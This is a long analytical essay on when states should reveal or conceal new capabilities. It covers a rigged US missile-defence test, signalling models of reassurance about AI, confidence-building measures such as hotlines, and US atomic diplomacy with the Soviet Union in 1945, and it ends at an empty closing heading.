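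The Homing Overlay Experiment was closer to a bluff. In four tests in 1983 and 1984, the United States tried to hit a missile's re-entry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead, with an interceptor. Officials first wanted to hide the true state of American missile defence from Moscow, and later to get Moscow to spend money on its own defences and on ways to defeat the American ones. The test directors planned to blow up the target if an interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth test, the directors removed the explosive but illuminated the target, which made it easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it.

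Mahnken quotes Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who recalled that Soviet leaders treated Reagan's missile-defence plan as a real threat. But Dobrynin was speaking of Reagan's statement about the plan, and Soviet leaders might have feared the plan even without the rigged test. The Defense Department dropped the deception, partly because the misses made it hard to present the system as reliable. It also feared that the United States would lose some of its reputation for technical superiority if Moscow uncovered the bluff.

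Mahnken doubts that the United States could use the same approach against China. The United States could afford to spend more than Moscow on a particular contest and still win, because the Soviet economy was much smaller. With China, each contest would have to cost the United States less than it cost China, perhaps much less.

### Revealing a capability in a crisis

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, ask when a state should reveal a secret capability during a crisis. They derive three reasons from a formal model, which they describe without giving its equations.

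A much stronger state can reveal a capability instead of applying military pressure. This works only if the rival notices the disclosure and recalculates the balance of power. If China blockaded Taiwan, for example, the United States should reveal a weapon for this purpose only if it was confident that it and its allies had the advantage. The running example fits this case, but it doesn't show why the gap in strength must be so large. If A's hidden chance were only 0.6, A would settle for the 60 that B already offers, but it could get 65 by revealing the capability and keeping a chance of 0.55. The requirement must come from another part of the model, and readers cannot judge how large the gap has to be without the equations.

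When the two sides are about equally strong, a state can reveal a capability to restrain a reckless rival. Jensen and colleagues draw on prospect theory, a psychological account in which people who believe they are losing accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. The defender needs detailed intelligence about the rival's leaders and their relations with the military. But the argument combines two different causes of recklessness. New evidence can correct leaders who have misjudged the balance of power. Leaders who expect to lose office after any compromise, however, may prefer even a small chance of victory to a settlement, and proof of the defender's strength will not change that.

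A state that has performed poorly in another war can also compensate by revealing a new capability before its rivals settle on a lower estimate of its strength. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues expected Russia, after its setbacks in Ukraine, to show off new weapons more than the United States would. But a state in that position also has the most reason to exaggerate, so its rivals have good reason to be sceptical.

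Mahnken thinks disclosure works better in peacetime, because a new weapon is unlikely to override the political pressures that drive a crisis. In a crisis, the rival has little time to build countermeasures, which helps the discloser, but it also has little time to assess the claim. Disclosure in a crisis is therefore best suited to capabilities that the rival's experts can recognise quickly, such as a new missile.

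### Applying the argument to AI

A missile test gives B a fair idea of what the missile would do in a war. An AI demonstration shows only that a system completed one task, under conditions that A chose. If A's system breaks into a test network, B's experts still have to guess whether it could break into B's own networks, and whether it would be good at planning a campaign or designing weapons. B might concede too little because its experts see only a clever hacking tool.

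A can also cheat with little effort by rehearsing on the chosen target, letting human experts do part of the work, or showing only the best of many attempts. The directors of the Homing Overlay Experiment gave their interceptor similar help, but they needed a real missile.

The easier the demonstration is to fake, the less B will concede. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A has the capability. B then puts A's chance of winning at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56 and will concede at most 66, less than the 70 A expects from war. B will concede 70 only if it comes to believe the chance that A has the capability is at least one-third. By Bayes' rule, the demonstration must then be at least twice as likely from a state that has the capability as from one that does not. If a state with the capability could stage it 90 per cent of the time and a bluffer 60 per cent, B would concede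 only about 68, and the two would still fight. If the bluffer could stage it only 10 per cent of the time, B would concede about 81. Both figures assume that the demonstration does not weaken the capability.

Mahnken suggests that the United States could hint at breakthroughs it has not made, or show off abandoned projects, to confuse rivals and make them waste money. But a government known for such tricks will find it harder to win concessions by revealing a real AI capability.

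A could make its claim more convincing by giving something up. For example, it might tell B about fifty unknown flaws in the software that runs B's power grid. A state that knew of few flaws would hesitate to give away so many, but one whose AI system finds them quickly could soon replace them. Telling B would be a costly signal, and it fits Green and Long's first condition because A can duplicate what it reveals. B could repair all fifty and still have reason to worry. But B would also learn roughly how fast A's system works, and might begin a thorough search of its own software.

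Green and Long's second condition is harder to meet, because A may have little idea how quickly B could respond. With stealth, the CIA had a spy in the right Soviet design bureau and could estimate that the Soviet Union needed about a decade to develop a new system. A rival that steals an AI model gets a working system at once, although it still needs computers to run it. In a RAND model of competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), the quality of the technology, the supply of hardware and the extent of deployment are separate parts of the leader's edge. If A's advantage comes mainly from having more chips, it loses less when B copies its AI model, so it can risk revealing more.

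Provoking a rival into spending looks much less attractive with AI. Soviet spending on radars and interceptors produced little that could threaten the United States. But if A's disclosure leads B to build data centres and train more researchers, B can use both for almost any military or civilian purpose, including catching up with A.

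## The case for disclosing capability to reassure rivals

A government that cannot see into a rival's AI programme may think it is more dangerous than it is. It may then attack, or rush its own systems into use, to escape a danger that does not exist. Advocates of reassurance want governments to show rivals what they have, so that the rivals stop preparing for the worst. The physicist Niels Bohr argued for openness about the atomic bomb on similar grounds.

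The five-year example shows how disclosure could prevent a war. B attacked because it expected A's chance of winning to rise to 0.8, which made waiting worth less to B than the 240 it expected from fighting at once. Suppose B is wrong, and A's chance will rise only to 0.6. If B waits, it can get 100 in the first year and 400 × 0.4 − 10 = 150 afterwards, a total of 250. B would wait if it knew the truth, and would do so for any rise up to 0.625.

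Here A benefits from proving that it is weaker than B thinks, whereas a government seeking leverage wants its rival to see how strong it is. A needs evidence because it would also claim a chance of 0.6 if its chance were about to reach 0.8.

### Capability and intention

If A's chance really will rise to 0.8, the same evidence confirms B's fear, and B attacks. Disclosing A's capability calms B only when the truth is milder than B feared. Otherwise A also has to convince B of what it will not do with that capability.

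That is difficult in the five-year example. Suppose A promises an even split every year. B gets 250 if A keeps the promise, but only 120 (50 and then 70) if A breaks it after the first year. B will attack unless it thinks A is at least 92 per cent likely to keep the promise.

A promise without any information about capability is not much better, because B cannot tell how much A is offering to give up and may not notice if A breaks its word.

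*Demonstrating Restraint* is the fullest treatment of the message about intentions. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a decision by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if AI would let it do so easily. They ask how adversaries could come to believe that the United States had made such a decision.

### The signalling game

Patell and Guest adapt models by Fearon and by Robert Powell, another theorist of war. At the start of their game, A is either restrained or aggressive. A knows which it is, but B knows only the odds. A chooses how costly a signal of restraint to send. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If B does not attack, A acquires a decisive strategic advantage and then chooses whether to use it against B.

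In an illustrative example, peace is worth 0 to both sides, and each loses 10 in a preventive war. If A uses its advantage, B loses 100. An aggressive A gains 50 by doing so, while a restrained A gains nothing. If A sends no signal, B attacks whenever it thinks A is more than 10 per cent likely to be aggressive, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 is as bad as a war.

Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek.

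| Signal | When A bears the cost | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if A breaks its promise | A public promise to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever A does later | Money spent on making AI models obey that promise |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever A does | Researchers who continue this work year after year |
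| Reducible costs | At once, but A recovers them by keeping its promise | AI chips held in another country, which A forfeits if it attacks |

Sunk costs fail as a signal in this game. A restrained A would give up as much as 10 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would give up as much as 60, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 50 later. It would therefore send any signal that a restrained A would send, so B learns nothing. Installment costs fail for the same reason. The result depends on both types of government losing the same amount in a war. A restrained government may dread war more, but in this example its loss from war would have to exceed 60 before it would give up more to avoid one than an aggressive government that loses 10.

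Another weakness of the AI example is that developers and governments want models to follow instructions anyway. A rival could therefore infer little about A's intentions from its research on this problem unless A spent much more on it than it otherwise would.

Tying hands can work because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive A does no better by attacking. Both types then make the promise and keep it, so B no longer needs to find out which type it faces.

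In a special case, the signal does reveal A's type. An aggressive government may fear that its lead will disappear unless it acts. If it would rather fight at once than leave its lead unused, and the penalty is at least 60, it will refuse to make the promise, so only a restrained government will make it.

### Finding a large enough penalty

It is unclear who would impose a penalty of 50. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need those dealings. Patell and Guest think a state would still lose something by ruining its reputation, though probably too little to make its promise credible.

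A government might reassure rivals by making it harder for itself to launch an AI-enabled first strike. It could have developers write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their models should behave, and require a public process for changing them. Congress could also take a larger part in decisions to use force. A law giving it that role would need to cover short operations. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might be over much sooner.

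With reducible costs, A hands over something valuable, such as AI chips, and loses it by attacking. This does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish A later. As with tying hands, the deposit has to be worth at least what an aggressive government would gain by attacking. If A could recover the deposit on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest housing the chips in a country over which A has little control, while A keeps using them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if A attacked. To recover them by force, A would have to strike the host and B at the same time.

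A deposit is also a gamble. In Patell and Guest's model, A loses it if B attacks anyway.

Two difficulties affect all these signals. One, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that AI may make A so strong and rich that a penalty that looks huge today becomes trivial. If an aggressive A's gain from domination grew from 50 to 500, a deposit of 50 would no longer restrain it. Patell and Guest suggest, speculatively, that the deposit could grow with A's economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

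The other is the type shift problem, which is that a government's intentions may change. New leaders may take office, or the present ones may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. If a restrained government may turn aggressive before it gains its advantage, B holds back only when

chance of the change ≤ cost of war to B ÷ loss to B if A uses its advantage.

With the numbers above, B attacks if it thinks this chance is greater than 10 per cent, even if it fully trusts A's present leaders.

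Patell and Guest apply this condition to tied hands, but it better fits signals that reveal present intentions. A penalty big enough to stop an aggressive government would also stop restrained leaders who later became aggressive, unless they came to value domination so much that the penalty no longer deterred them. The type shift problem is therefore a reason to prefer measures that change what A gains by attacking over measures that reveal what its leaders are like. Appointing officials with a record of restraint, which Patell and Guest also suggest, is a weaker measure because it only reveals what the leaders are like. Regular diplomacy helps somewhat because it keeps giving B new evidence about A's leaders.

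### Removing the option of attack

A could also try to make an attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, A could ensure that its AI systems lack the abilities that would give it a decisive advantage, such as designing revolutionary weapons. Or it could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them for such purposes, even on the government's orders.

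If government B believed a guarantee that government A's AI systems would refuse to design weapons, it would not need to fear A's intentions, but developers do not know how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Abilities useful for weapons may also emerge as a system improves generally, so A would have to suppress them deliberately. Even a system that refused to design weapons could contribute to ordinary science that A later used to build them. If A blocked that research too, it would lose much of the benefit of AI.

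Because AI systems help to build their successors, a guarantee would also have to cover every later system that the present one helped to create. Patell and Guest warn that binding later systems in this way could be dangerous, because developers may need to change the goals of an AI system that turns out to be unsafe. It could also make bad principles permanent. B would also need technical checks on the systems it knew about, and others to rule out hidden ones.

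Weapons might be easier to limit than AI models. In 1986, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that prevent or limit offensive use. A weapon that fired only in response to aggression would have to detect aggression, and both sides would have reason to deceive it. A missile that disabled itself on entering B's airspace would only have to determine its own location. But a few such missiles would do little to reassure B if the rest of A's arsenal had no such limits.

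Patell and Guest also discuss automatic degradation, in which a first strike by A would trigger the loss of some of its own assets. For example, a switch might cut power to A's military data centres. This would punish an attack but not prevent it. B might try to set off the switch with false evidence, so A would need to be more certain that nobody could fake the trigger as the punishment grew. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and they don't claim it should.

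### When disclosure makes reassurance harder

The game assumes the hardest case, in which A will certainly gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is difficult in that case and might require technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy effort. They think it is more feasible when the rival is unsure about both American capabilities and intentions, because the United States then has to lower the rival's fear only enough to keep it from attacking. If the rival also expects to catch up eventually, the reassurance has to last only until it does.

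In the game, B's expected loss from waiting is lower if B is unsure whether A will gain a decisive advantage at all. The expected loss is then 100 × the chance that A gains the advantage × the chance that A would use it. B holds back as long as this is no more than 10.

| B's estimate of the chance that A gains a decisive advantage | Highest chance of A using it that B will tolerate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
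| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A will gain the advantage and a 30 per cent chance that A would then use it. B's expected loss is 6, so it waits. Hoping to build trust, A opens its laboratories to B's experts, who find a far better system than they expected. B now thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A will gain the advantage. Its expected loss rises to 24, so it attacks, although it has learned nothing bad about A's intentions. To prevent this, A would have had to lower B's estimate of the chance that A would use the advantage from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent or less.

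Honest disclosure can therefore remove the doubt that was keeping the peace. But it makes peace more likely if inspection lowers B's estimate from 80 per cent to 20. Disclosure suits a government whose rival overestimates it, while a government that really is close to a decisive advantage needs to make its commitments credible first. If governments with modest systems open them to inspection, B may take a refusal as a sign of strength and attack a government that only wanted to protect its commercial secrets.

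Even measures meant to show good intentions can reveal capability. Patell and Guest suggest closer congressional oversight of the Pentagon's most secret programmes for AI-derived weapons. But they warn that a rival could take this as a sign that such weapons were coming, and might speed up its own work or even attack. They expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, because a new oversight rule is only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is coming. A government could reduce the risk by adopting such rules early and for all advanced weapons, so that their timing revealed little about AI.

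### Confidence-building measures

Governments can reassure one another through more modest steps called confidence-building measures, which reduce uncertainty and mistrust, often without a binding treaty. During the Cold War, these included direct telephone lines between capitals and invitations to watch military exercises.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley held to adapt this practice to AI. The participants, who included people from AI companies, government and universities, proposed crisis hotlines, shared information about incidents, published descriptions of AI systems, marks identifying AI-generated content, joint testing, simulated crises, and shared datasets and evaluations.

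A hotline could help B find out whether an AI system or a human commander was responsible for a dangerous act, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon crossing the United States, China's military refused a call from the US defense secretary. Sharing reports of incidents would help governments learn from each other's accidents, but the participants could not agree on which events should count as incidents.

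Some proposals deal directly with capability. A system card, in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results, can inform B about the model without telling B how to build it. But outsiders often cannot check the card, and Shoker and colleagues note that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. They recommend supporting system cards with joint red teaming, in which experts from several parties probe a model for dangerous abilities. NATO's Locked Shields cyber exercise brought together more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022, but working with allies is much easier than letting a rival's experts probe a new model.

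Other measures reveal very little capability. A government could publish the names of the officials who must approve the use of especially worrying systems. It could also share tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. These are easier to share than research on making models stronger, although laws on weapons-related information limit what developers can exchange. Marks on AI-generated content would help people identify fakes, such as the March 2022 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. But people can remove some of these marks simply by compressing the image, and governments that want to deny responsibility have little reason to use them.

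The United States and China have since taken up at least three of the proposals in some form. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents that combines a hotline with incident sharing. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The workshop's question about which incidents count is still open. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments must first require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other.

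These measures are best suited to preventing a war that starts from an accident or a misunderstanding. A hotline would not stop A from using a decisive advantage, and B knows this. More broadly, the measures get officials talking regularly, which gives them somewhere to negotiate stronger commitments.

### Does reassurance give too much away?

Critics object that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries, least of all by limiting what it can do with its strongest technology. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because a preventive war would do the country extreme harm even if it won. They point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

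Their reply depends on how likely and how damaging a preventive war would be. Suppose A loses 1 unit of value by adopting a set of restraint measures. If it would lose 10 units in a war, the measures are worthwhile only if they reduce the chance of war by more than 10 percentage points, which is impossible if that chance was only 5 per cent. If it would lose 100 units, a reduction of just over one point is enough. Among nuclear powers, even a small risk of war could therefore justify measures that require fairly large sacrifices.

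Critics could also worry that once A can make credible commitments, B may threaten war to extract more of them. Patell and Guest recognise this danger and suggest that researchers focus on ways of making commitments that are specific to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty.

Restraint in their sense requires A to give up less than critics may fear. A could not threaten a rival's survival, but it could still use AI to bargain hard over trade or territory. This narrowness also limits how much restraint can reassure B. In the five-year example, B attacks because of the terms it expects A to demand later, and a promise to respect B's sovereignty would not change those terms.

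To reassure B in that case, A would have to bind itself to something like the even split. That would be a real concession, but A would still be slightly better off than if it fought the war.

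## What revealing the atomic bomb won in 1945

In 1945 the United States had to decide what to tell the Soviet Union, its wartime ally, about the atomic bomb. Some officials wanted to keep it secret, some hoped to bargain with it, and others thought openness could prevent an arms race. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) collects minutes, diaries and intercepted telegrams from those months. These records make 1945 the best-documented case of a government bargaining with a new capability before it understood what that capability could do.

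### What nobody knew about the bomb

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, estimated in April 1945 that each bomb would have the force of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). Scientists expected less from the plutonium design, which they tested in the New Mexico desert on 16 July in an explosion code-named Trinity. According to *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory that designed the bomb, they planned the test for yields of 100 to 10,000 tons. Six days before the test, they thought 4,000 tons most likely.

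Some of the scientists bet on the size of the Trinity explosion. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct American wartime research, recorded guesses from zero to 18,000 tons of TNT, and perhaps one of 50,000, in his *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*, published by the National Security Archive. George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives work, bet on about 1,000 tons. The actual yield was about 20,000 tons, five times the planners' best guess, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Enormous Uncertainties*.

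The Americans learned the bomb's yield on the morning of the Trinity test, but they learned much less about its radiation. Two weeks later Groves told George Marshall, the army chief of staff, that troops could enter the blast area within half an hour of an explosion. On 28 August, three weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Groves was still dismissing Japanese reports of radiation sickness as propaganda. His deputy went to Japan in September and found the reports essentially correct.

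American leaders also doubted that the bomb would end the war. On 23 July Marshall could not say whether they still needed the Soviet Union to join the fight against Japan. On 12 August, after two atomic attacks, army intelligence thought that further bombs would have no decisive effect in the next 30 days if Japan fought on. The next day, two officers discussed how atomic bombs could support an invasion. Truman was considering a third atomic attack on 14 August, only hours before he received Japan's surrender, according to a British telegram described in the National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017). Secrecy had made planning harder. According to the U.S. Army's official history, the strategic planners never considered atomic weapons, and only a handful of top officials knew about the project.

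### Bohr's proposal to tell Moscow early

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who advised the Manhattan Project, wanted the United States and Britain to approach the Soviet Union about joint control before the bomb was ready, but he did not propose handing over designs. He expected other countries to build the weapon eventually, and he thought Stalin would be more likely to believe an offer made before the bomb had become a threat. In May 1944, he warned Churchill of how the weapon could change relations between states (Bohr 1944, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*).

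Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea that September. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the code word for atomic research, they agreed to keep the matter in "the utmost secrecy" and to continue collaborating after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

The secret had already leaked to the Soviet Union. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Stalin learned of British atomic research in September 1941, and Roosevelt knew by September 1943 that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The American and British leaders were therefore hiding a project that Stalin knew about, and he could see that they were hiding it.

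Some of Roosevelt's advisers were closer to Bohr's view. Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, argued in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that a full exchange of scientific information among all countries would greatly reduce the danger of a secret race. On 30 September Bush and Conant warned the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, about the limits of secrecy and recommended international inspection. The historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg think Bush and Conant wrote to him because Roosevelt seemed to believe that the United States and Britain could keep their monopoly after the war.

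### A demonstration or a surprise attack

In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could keep its monopoly for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts, and that a surprise attack would make it harder to agree on international control. It proposed revealing the bomb by exploding it in a desert or on a barren island.

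The Franck Report's recommendation of a demonstration depended on whether governments would reach an agreement immediately afterward. Without one, Franck and colleagues wrote, the demonstration would start an unlimited arms race, and the United States should instead delay that race as long as possible to increase its lead. The report thus supports openness only if a deal is likely.

F. G. Gosling's official history *The Manhattan Project* recounts that a panel of four leading project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, concluded that demonstrating the bomb in a technical test would not convince Japan to surrender. They were writing a month before the Trinity test and had reason to worry about a weak explosion. Oppenheimer reputedly bet on a yield of 200 tons, and an explosion that small might have persuaded Japan that it had little to fear.

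The panel wanted to tell the Soviet Union and other allies about the bomb before the United States used it. Marshall suggested inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the Trinity test, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy, recommended disclosing much less. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the committee decided on 21 June that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. It also decided that Truman should mention to Stalin, at the Potsdam conference in July, that he was preparing to use a new kind of weapon against Japan.

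### Truman's remark at Potsdam

After the Potsdam session of 24 July, Truman walked round the table and told Stalin that the United States had a new and unusually destructive weapon. Stalin replied that he was glad and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. No official record of the exchange has been found, but the Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note* gives four accounts of it. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, recalled Truman saying that he had told Stalin about a new bomb and the plan to use it. Truman does not call the weapon atomic in any of the accounts. Admiral Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, gathered from him that Stalin had no idea what Truman was talking about.

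Stalin already knew about the bomb from several agents, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Truman's remark was too vague to give him leverage over Stalin, and he attached no demand to it. It also did little to reassure Stalin, because Truman offered no talks about control. Stalin could tell from the remark that Truman was still withholding most of what he knew.

Byrnes hoped the bomb would keep the Soviet Union out of the last stage of the war. His assistant Walter Brown wrote in his journal on 24 July that Byrnes expected Japan to surrender before Moscow could gain much, according to slides from Stanford University. The bomb may have had the opposite effect. Stalin had told Truman at Potsdam that he would enter the war on 15 August, but he declared war on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima. According to an American Heritage article, the bombing made him hurry. But 8 August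 was also the date Stalin had originally promised, exactly three months after the war in Europe ended.

### What the bombs won from Japan

The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 70,000 people immediately, and the Nagasaki bomb killed at least 39,000 three days later. Many more died afterwards. Japan surrendered on 14 August, so using the bombs may have won the largest possible concession. However, the Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two bombings, so the effect of the bombs is hard to isolate. Burr describes how historians disagree about it. Sadao Asada emphasises the shock of the bombs, and Richard Frank considers the Soviet attack significant but not decisive. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that the Soviet invasion, rather than the two bombs, was enough to change Japan's diplomacy.

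The Japanese cabinet remained divided even after these events, and the emperor had to intervene twice. The American reply to Japan's first offer also left the emperor's future ambiguous enough for him to accept it. Japan had lost two cities and could hardly doubt the weapon's power, but it bargained over terms.

On 12 August the US government published the Smyth Report, an account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It described the main methods of producing material for a bomb but left out how to build the weapon. Officials wanted to inform the American public and set a limit on what project scientists could say. American leaders asked the Soviet Union for nothing in exchange, although the report also helped Soviet scientists by confirming which of several expensive methods had worked.

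### Stimson against Byrnes

At the start of the summer, Stimson still believed the bomb could give the United States leverage over the Soviet Union. In May he had compared American power over Moscow to a "royal straight flush". On 6 June he and Truman agreed that the Soviet Union could become a partner in atomic energy only if it settled disputes over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria.

By September Stimson had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) wrote that demanding political change inside Russia in return for sharing the bomb would cause resentment that made the change less likely. He warned that if the Americans kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet leaders would grow more suspicious and work harder to build their own. He proposed a direct offer to Moscow, after consulting Britain.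 The three countries would stop making and improving bombs, and the United States would lock away those it had if all three promised never to use one without the others' consent. They might also share the benefits of civilian atomic energy.

Stimson admitted that the offer might help the Soviet Union build a bomb a little sooner. He thought this was less dangerous than a hostile Soviet Union building one anyway, perhaps in as little as four years.

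Byrnes preferred to negotiate first. He left for a meeting of foreign ministers in London that opened on 11 September. Stimson noted in his diary that Byrnes wanted to have the bomb as an implied threat. While Byrnes was away, Stimson presented his proposal to the cabinet. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the cabinet mostly discussed whether to give away atomic secrets. About 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned in polls that month opposed sharing them. But Patterson pointed out in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that Stimson had not proposed to reveal how to make the bomb.

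Truman told Stimson he agreed, then put off the approach to Moscow. On 3 October he announced talks with Britain and Canada, and five days later he said the United States would not share the engineering details. In a digest held by the Wilson Center, the Soviet news agency TASS reported a Washington newspaper's view that Moscow would almost certainly read an American statement as an attempt to apply pressure.

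### The failure in London

At the London meeting, Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The ministers adjourned on 2 October with little progress, and Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

The Soviet documents suggest that the dispute had other causes. In a telegram to Truman, Stalin defended Molotov's position on which countries could take part in drafting the peace treaties (*The Chairman of the Council of People's Commissars of the Soviet Union*, 1945). On 28 September, Molotov told Stalin that it would be better to let the conference fail than to make significant concessions to Byrnes (*Telegram from Foreign Affairs of the USSR, V.M. Molotov to the Chairman*, 1945). He wanted the United States to recognise the governments of Romania and Bulgaria or to accept an Allied council for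 occupied Japan. He also thought the Soviet Union had leverage, because Byrnes wanted to show that the meeting had succeeded. His telegram does not mention the bomb. Molotov's joke shows that he had it in mind, but he evidently did not think it obliged him to give way.

The running example helps to explain why. There, A's capability makes B willing to concede up to 90 instead of 60, but only because war follows if B refuses. In London, a refusal was most likely to lead to more deadlock, since few people in 1945 expected the United States to bomb Moscow over the government of Romania. Suppose B keeps 50 in a deadlock and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that A will fight. War is worth 40 to B without A's capability and 10 with it. B then expects 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 40 = 49.5 from refusing if A lacks the capability, and 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 10 = 48 if A has it. So the capability gains A only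 1.5, compared with 30 if war were certain. A government that hoped to win trade concessions by revealing a powerful AI system would have the same difficulty unless its rival believed that it would use the system if talks failed.

David Holloway gives a further reason in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet bomb project. Stalin worried less about an immediate atomic attack than about American attempts to extract concessions, and he thought yielding would invite more demands. Holloway concludes that the bomb probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise.

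The bomb may have helped the United States more over Hokkaido, one of Japan's main islands, than at the London talks. On 16 August Stalin asked to occupy the northern half of the island. Truman refused, and Stalin called off the landing. The bomb may have made Stalin more cautious, but American control of the surrender and the size of the American forces nearby could also explain his decision.

### The Soviet bomb

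Soviet scientists had begun small-scale work on a bomb during the war. On 8 August, two days after Hiroshima, Stalin told the American ambassador that the Soviet Union was working on the problem. On 20 August he put a much larger programme under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the chief of his security police.

In public, Soviet officials played down the American bomb. Time reported that autumn that the newspaper Izvestia had angrily denied that the bomb made Japan surrender. Soviet embassy staff who visited Hiroshima accused the Japanese press of exaggerating the effects. Romei (2020), in *The Soviet Union and the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, notes that none of the visitors was a scientist, and thinks they wrote what Stalin wanted to hear. Molotov sent their report to Stalin and Beria in November. Stalin had reason to play the bomb down while trying to copy it,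 because appearing unimpressed reduced what the Americans could expect to gain from their monopoly.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. In September 1945 the best-qualified American experts thought it would need four to twenty years without outside help. Later forecasts were less accurate, and in July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date. Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so even perfect secrecy would probably have prolonged the American monopoly by only two or three years.

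Stalin did not announce the test, but American aircraft collected radioactive debris from it, and on 23 September Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. Michael Gordin describes this episode in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). If a government tries to conceal a new capability, its rival may announce it instead.

### Was the bomb meant to intimidate Moscow?

Historians have argued since the 1960s about "atomic diplomacy", the use of the bomb to influence the Soviet Union. Gar Alperovitz holds that this aim was central to the decision to bomb Japan. He says Truman's advisers knew from intercepted telegrams that the emperor wanted peace, and recognised that Japan would probably stop fighting if it was promised it could keep its emperor and the Soviet Union declared war. Alperovitz also relies on the diaries of Stimson and the former ambassador Joseph Davies. In May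 1945 Truman told Davies that he wanted to delay his meeting with Stalin until after the first atomic test.

Barton Bernstein thinks that Truman mainly wanted to end the war quickly and that influence over Moscow was a "bonus". He emphasises that Truman inherited a plan to use the bomb and never questioned it. Groves had told Truman in April that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Bernstein, Frank and Hasegawa read the intercepted telegrams differently from Alperovitz. In late July the Japanese foreign minister was still rejecting unconditional surrender, and in early August his government could not agree on peace terms to propose.

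Bernstein's account fits the documents better. The plan to use the bomb against Japan predated Truman's presidency, and the evidence from Davies is weak because his papers contain several versions of the same diary entries. But Alperovitz is right that Stimson and Byrnes expected the bomb to help them against Moscow. When Truman read the full report on Trinity, he told Stimson that it gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence".

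Gordin complicates both accounts in *Five Days in August* (2007). He argues that many American officials saw the bomb as one more powerful weapon until Japan surrendered, and only afterwards came to see it as revolutionary. If he is right, historians should be careful about reading a settled atomic strategy into documents from before 14 August. The dispute is mostly about American motives, so neither side's documents show that the bomb won anything from Stalin. Molotov's telegram and Holloway's Soviet sources are better evidence of whether it did.

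### Would earlier disclosure have prevented the arms race?

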